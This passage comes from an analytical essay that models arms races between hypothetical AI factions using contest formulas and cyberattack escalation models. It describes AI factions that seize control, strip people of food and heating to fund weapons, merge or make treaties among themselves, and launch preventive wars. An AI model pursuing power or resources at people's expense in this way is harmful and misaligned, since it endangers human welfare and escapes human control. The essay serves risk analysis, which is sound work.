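| 4 to 1 | 6.25B |
| 10 to 1 | 12.1B |

Countries rarely compete for a prize worth several times what they can spare in a year. A disputed border or colony is worth much less, which is one reason ordinary arms races stop far short of total mobilization. The stakes are higher in a fight for survival because the loser forfeits its future output as well as whatever was in dispute.

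Suppose the winner takes over the loser's industry and controls spare output of 2B a year. If the factions competed each year for only that year's output, V would be 2B and each would spend half of what it had. If one year's contest decided who controlled both economies for two years, V would be 4B and both would spend everything. If control were permanent and the factions valued each year's output 5 percent less than the last, V would be about 40B, ten times the 4B threshold.

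That last figure assumes that one year's weapons decide the contest permanently. If the chance of a decisive fight were only one in twenty each year, the expected prize would fall to 2B and each faction would again spend half its spare output. A struggle for survival can therefore easily cross the threshold, but only if the factions expect a decisive fight soon.

Spite would lower the threshold. Clifton warns that training which rewards AI systems for beating their opponents could favour spite, because harming an opponent improves a system's own rank. If each faction counts a loss of 1 to its rival as a gain of s to itself, each spends V(1 + s)/4. The threshold then falls from 4B to about 2.7B if s is 0.5, and to 2B if s is 1, which means a faction cares only about the difference between itself and its rival. A spiteful faction would also value imposing costs on its rival even if doing so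 brought no other benefit.

A richer faction can exhaust a poorer one without ever making it spend the larger amount. Suppose the prize is worth 16, both sides have the same costs, and the poorer faction spends all it has, which is 1. The richer faction does best by spending 3, which wins it three-quarters of the prize. It has driven its rival to total mobilization, but at an exchange ratio of one-third.

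#### More than two factions

If n equal factions compete for a prize worth V, each spends V(n − 1)/n², which falls as n grows. But if the factions divide a fixed world economy, each also has less to spend. If W is the world's total spare output, each faction has W/n.

| Factions | Each spends | Together they spend | Prize at which all spend everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.50V | 2W |
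| 3 | 0.22V | 0.67V | 1.5W |
| 5 | 0.16V | 0.80V | 1.25W |
| 10 | 0.09V | 0.90V | 1.11W |

Dividing the same economy among more factions therefore makes total mobilization easier to reach, but it also makes a deliberate cost-imposing strategy less attractive. If faction A spends heavily to wear down faction B, faction C gains from B's weakness without spending anything, and A has less left to defend itself against C. With many factions, total mobilization is more likely to result from each arming for its own safety than from any of them trying to exhaust a rival.

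### The ruler who is indifferent to the people

In the contest formula, a faction gives up something it values when it buys weapons. In 1967 Schelling described a ruler who gives up much less because he is indifferent to the population, perhaps as the military occupant of someone else's country. If a fuel shortage leaves houses cold, this ruler loses nothing. He also gains nothing from saving fuel if the army only requisitions less from the inhabitants as a result. In Schelling's words, the cost is "passed along to somebody outside the contest".

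Schelling was warning planners that if they counted cold houses as a cost to the enemy, they would think their strategy was working while the enemy's forces remained as strong as before.

An AI faction that placed no value on people would be in that ruler's position. Suppose it produces 100 units a year, of which 40 maintain its machines, 30 support the people in its territory and 30 expand its industry. A rival spends 10 on a new weapon that takes 20 to counter. A government that cared about its people would lose something it valued wherever it made the cuts, and might look for a settlement. The indifferent faction takes all 20 from the people. Its industry grows as fast as before, and it still gets every weapon it had planned to buy.

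Despite a favorable exchange ratio of 2, the rival has gained nothing, because the faction can take 10 more from the people before it must give up anything it wants. A rival that understood this would ignore the first 30 of imposed costs and look for a way to impose more than that. If the rival were also indifferent to the people, neither side would have any reason to stop for their sake.

Even harsh governments have had practical reasons to provide for their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have relied on citizens for labour, taxes and soldiers, which pushed rulers to provide schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil income need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces with people, who can refuse orders or join a revolt. If AI systems did the work, produced the revenue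 and guarded the factories, a faction could cut its citizens' food and heating without losing output or risking its control.

A faction that needs no workers would count people's food as spare output too. In the example, this raises its spare output from 30 to 60, so two equal factions would reach total mobilization only at a prize of 240. But each faction would take the people's 30 first, and it would already be spending 30 on arms at a prize of 120. People could therefore lose all their food while both factions were still putting half their spare output into growth.

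The size of the people's share also matters. If the faction's own activities grew a hundredfold and the population stayed the same, the people would use less than half of 1 percent of output. Taking that share would add almost nothing to the faction's arms, so a faction that cared about people even slightly would probably leave it alone. A completely indifferent faction would still take it. Its new factories and power stations could also take over farmland, even if it never decided to cut people's consumption.

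#### The disadvantage of caring

Some factions might care a great deal about people, because companies and governments will try to build AI systems that serve human interests. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that agents that serve their users well will both cooperate and compete, as people do. But a faction loyal to a few owners could be indifferent to everyone else.

A faction that cared about the people whose money it spent would be at a disadvantage against one that didn't. If it therefore counted each unit of spending as four times as costly as its rival did, it would win only 20 percent of the prize in the contest model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues more generally that AI systems that do not put power first will probably lose influence to those that do.

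The caring faction would also be easier to threaten. Rivals could drain its resources by endangering its people, because it would give up resources to protect them, whereas the same threat would not work on an indifferent faction. Clifton mentions surrogate goals as a possible remedy. Designers would make an AI system take a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat to what its overseers value. If a rival then made the harmless threat and carried it out, nobody would get hurt. This would work only if rivals found the harmless threat at least as effective as the harmful one.

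### Two models of AI-driven races

Two economic models from 2026 differ on whether a race settles down when both sides use AI. They concern cyberattacks on companies and banks, so they are only analogies for a struggle between factions.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, uses a version of the contest formula in which the attacker's AI has two effects. It makes attacks stronger and it makes the defender's AI less effective. The chance of a successful attack is

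q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + D))

Here q₀ is the chance before either side uses AI, h is how much AI strengthens the attack, and D is the protection that the defender's AI adds. If q₀ is 20 percent and the defender buys enough protection to make D equal 3, the chance falls to about 6 percent. If the attacker then doubles h, it rises to 11 percent, and if the attacker's AI also halves D, it rises to 17 percent. The more protection a defender has bought, the more there is for an attacker to undermine, so defensive spending can give the attacker a reason to spend more.

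The race in Bono's model nevertheless settles, because each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before. Under the model's assumptions, it reaches the same steady state wherever the two sides start. If the attacker's AI does little damage to defences, the attacker soon gives up. If it does a lot, both sides keep investing heavily in what Bono calls "a costly steady state". The proof doesn't cover defences that weaken exponentially as the attacker improves, because the race could then have several steady states.

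A steady level of spending could still be more than the factions can afford. Bono's model sets no budget limit for its players, so it doesn't rule out a steady level above B. Factions moving toward such a level would run out of spare output before reaching it and stay at total mobilization.

The race can run away in the model of Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, follow an attacker's capability, a, and a defender's stock of prevention, P, which stands for the weaknesses it has already removed:

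growth of a = a(μe^(−θP) − δ)

growth of P = π − ξa

The attacker's capability grows by itself at rate μ and decays at rate δ, and prevention slows its growth. The defender adds π of prevention each period, but a more capable attacker opens new weaknesses at rate ξ.

Nagaraj and Lee offer only illustrative parameters, so this example uses π = 2, ξ = 1, μ = 0.4, δ = 0.1 and θ = 1. With these values, capability stops growing when P is about 1.4, and prevention keeps up only while a is below 2. If P starts at 1.4 and a at 1, prevention builds up and the attacker's capability shrinks towards zero. If a starts at 3 instead, prevention declines, capability starts to grow, and the defender never catches up. A line divides the starting points that lead to containment from those that lead to runaway growth, so two races that start close together can end very differently.

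The cost of monitoring for attacks can also escalate. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, monitoring has to grow as fast as the attacker's capability. If it costs 2 in the first year and the defender discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the total cost in today's money is 2/(0.10 − g), where g is the annual growth rate of the attacker's capability. The total is 40 if g is 5 percent and 100 if g is 8 percent. A defender with a budget of 50 can keep up only if g is 6 percent or less. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that "no finite budget" is enough beyond this threshold, but their formula supports that only when g reaches the 10 percent discount rate. Between 6 and 10 percent, a bigger budget would be enough.

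They recommend removing a dangerous capability altogether, for example by withdrawing an AI agent's authority to make certain payments. This is a one-time expense, and it works however capable the attacker becomes. An AI faction could likewise disconnect a weapons factory from outside networks, but missiles could still reach it.

The two models differ mainly in what limits the attacker. Bono's attacker adds AI until the cost of more would exceed the benefit. In Nagaraj and Lee's runaway case, capability grows without drawing on a budget. Real factions would need energy and chips for that growth, so a runaway race between them would end when one side won or when both had committed everything. If AI systems became good at improving themselves, growth might follow Nagaraj and Lee's pattern until energy or chips ran short.

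### What might stop the race

Cheap countermeasures saved the Soviet Union from having to copy SDI, and AI factions would look for similar savings. These countermeasures would make particular weapons a poor investment, but they wouldn't necessarily reduce total spending. In the contest formula, spending depends on the ratio between the two sides' costs. If every weapon became ten times cheaper for both, each would buy ten times as many and spend the same amount. A cheap countermeasure that only one side has reduces spending because it widens the gap between their costs, but that gap might close quickly if AI systems copied each other's designs. Countermeasures would help most if they made attack so difficult that a modest defence was enough for safety.

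A faction that had fallen far behind might give up, as the discouragement effect predicts. But if the prize is worth 40B and each side's share of it equals its share of the total effort, both would spend everything at any cost ratio up to about 38 to 1. A faction that expects its rival to destroy it also has little reason to save its resources. It would be more likely to stop if its rival credibly offered to leave it something in return for surrender.

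Growth gives factions a better reason to hold back early. Suppose a faction that reinvests all its spare output doubles its industry every year. After five years it would have 32 times its original industry, while a faction that put half its spare output into arms would have about 7.6 times. The faction that waited could then build far more weapons than its rival. But waiting is safe only if nobody attacks in the meantime, and an unarmed faction would be an easy target in the first year. The reason to wait also weakens when land, energy or minerals run short and reinvestment brings less growth. Peaceful growth might only postpone the race until both sides had more industry to put into it, and people would still be competing with the new industry for land and power.

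#### Agreements and mergers

Factions would gain a lot from a deal to disarm. Two equal factions on the threshold can each expect half the prize whether both arm or neither does, so a deal would let each keep the B it had planned to spend.

AI systems may be able to make such deals more trustworthy than human governments can. Clifton suggests they could make copies of themselves and let their rivals inspect the copies. If full disclosure would expose a weakness, the copies could inspect each other and report only what a bargain required. Two systems could also build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty, which would amount to a merger. Factions built from the same model might refrain from aggression because each expected the other to reason as it did, though philosophers disagree about whether that is a sound reason.

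These solutions may arrive too late. Clifton thinks that early AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could inspect a rival or design a trustworthy successor. A faction that spent time building more transparent systems could also fall behind rivals that were arming. Better ways of making commitments are risky too, because a faction could use them to bind itself to threats as well as treaties. In early 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* described many of the results on credible commitment and mutual transparency as still theoretical.

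A treaty between factions would protect people only if someone in the negotiations wanted it to. A comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes a ruling AI, Consensus-1, that enforces a treaty on the others. One rival may use at most 25 percent of the resources in space and another at most 50 percent, with the rest left for people to obtain through companies and markets. Two factions indifferent to people could just as easily agree to take half each. They would stop wasting resources on arms, but neither would have a reason to return what it had taken from people.

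#### Attack before exhaustion

A race can also end early because one side attacks. In Fearon's model, this happens when a stable level of arms would cost too much to reach. That level rises with the amount a side can build before the other notices. If an attacker needs 1.5 times as many weapons as the defender, each side stops at three weapons when it can build one per round, but at fifteen when it can build five. AI factions might find it easy to hide new software and hard to hide new power stations, so the danger would depend on which mattered more in a war.

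A faction that expected its rival to grow much stronger would have a motive for preventive war. Clifton notes that the rising side could remove this motive by promising to limit its growth or compensate the other, but only if the promise was credible. In Fearon's model, when only one side in a race wants conquest, the side that wants security tends to arm more, and war is not very likely. Two factions that both wanted conquest would have less reason to hold back.

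If a faction attacked early, people would face a war where they live instead of a gradual loss of food and energy. Clifton also warns that a conflict people would find terrible might not be so bad for the AI systems fighting it. A faction that kept copies of its systems in many places could lose several cities and still prefer the war to another decade of arming.
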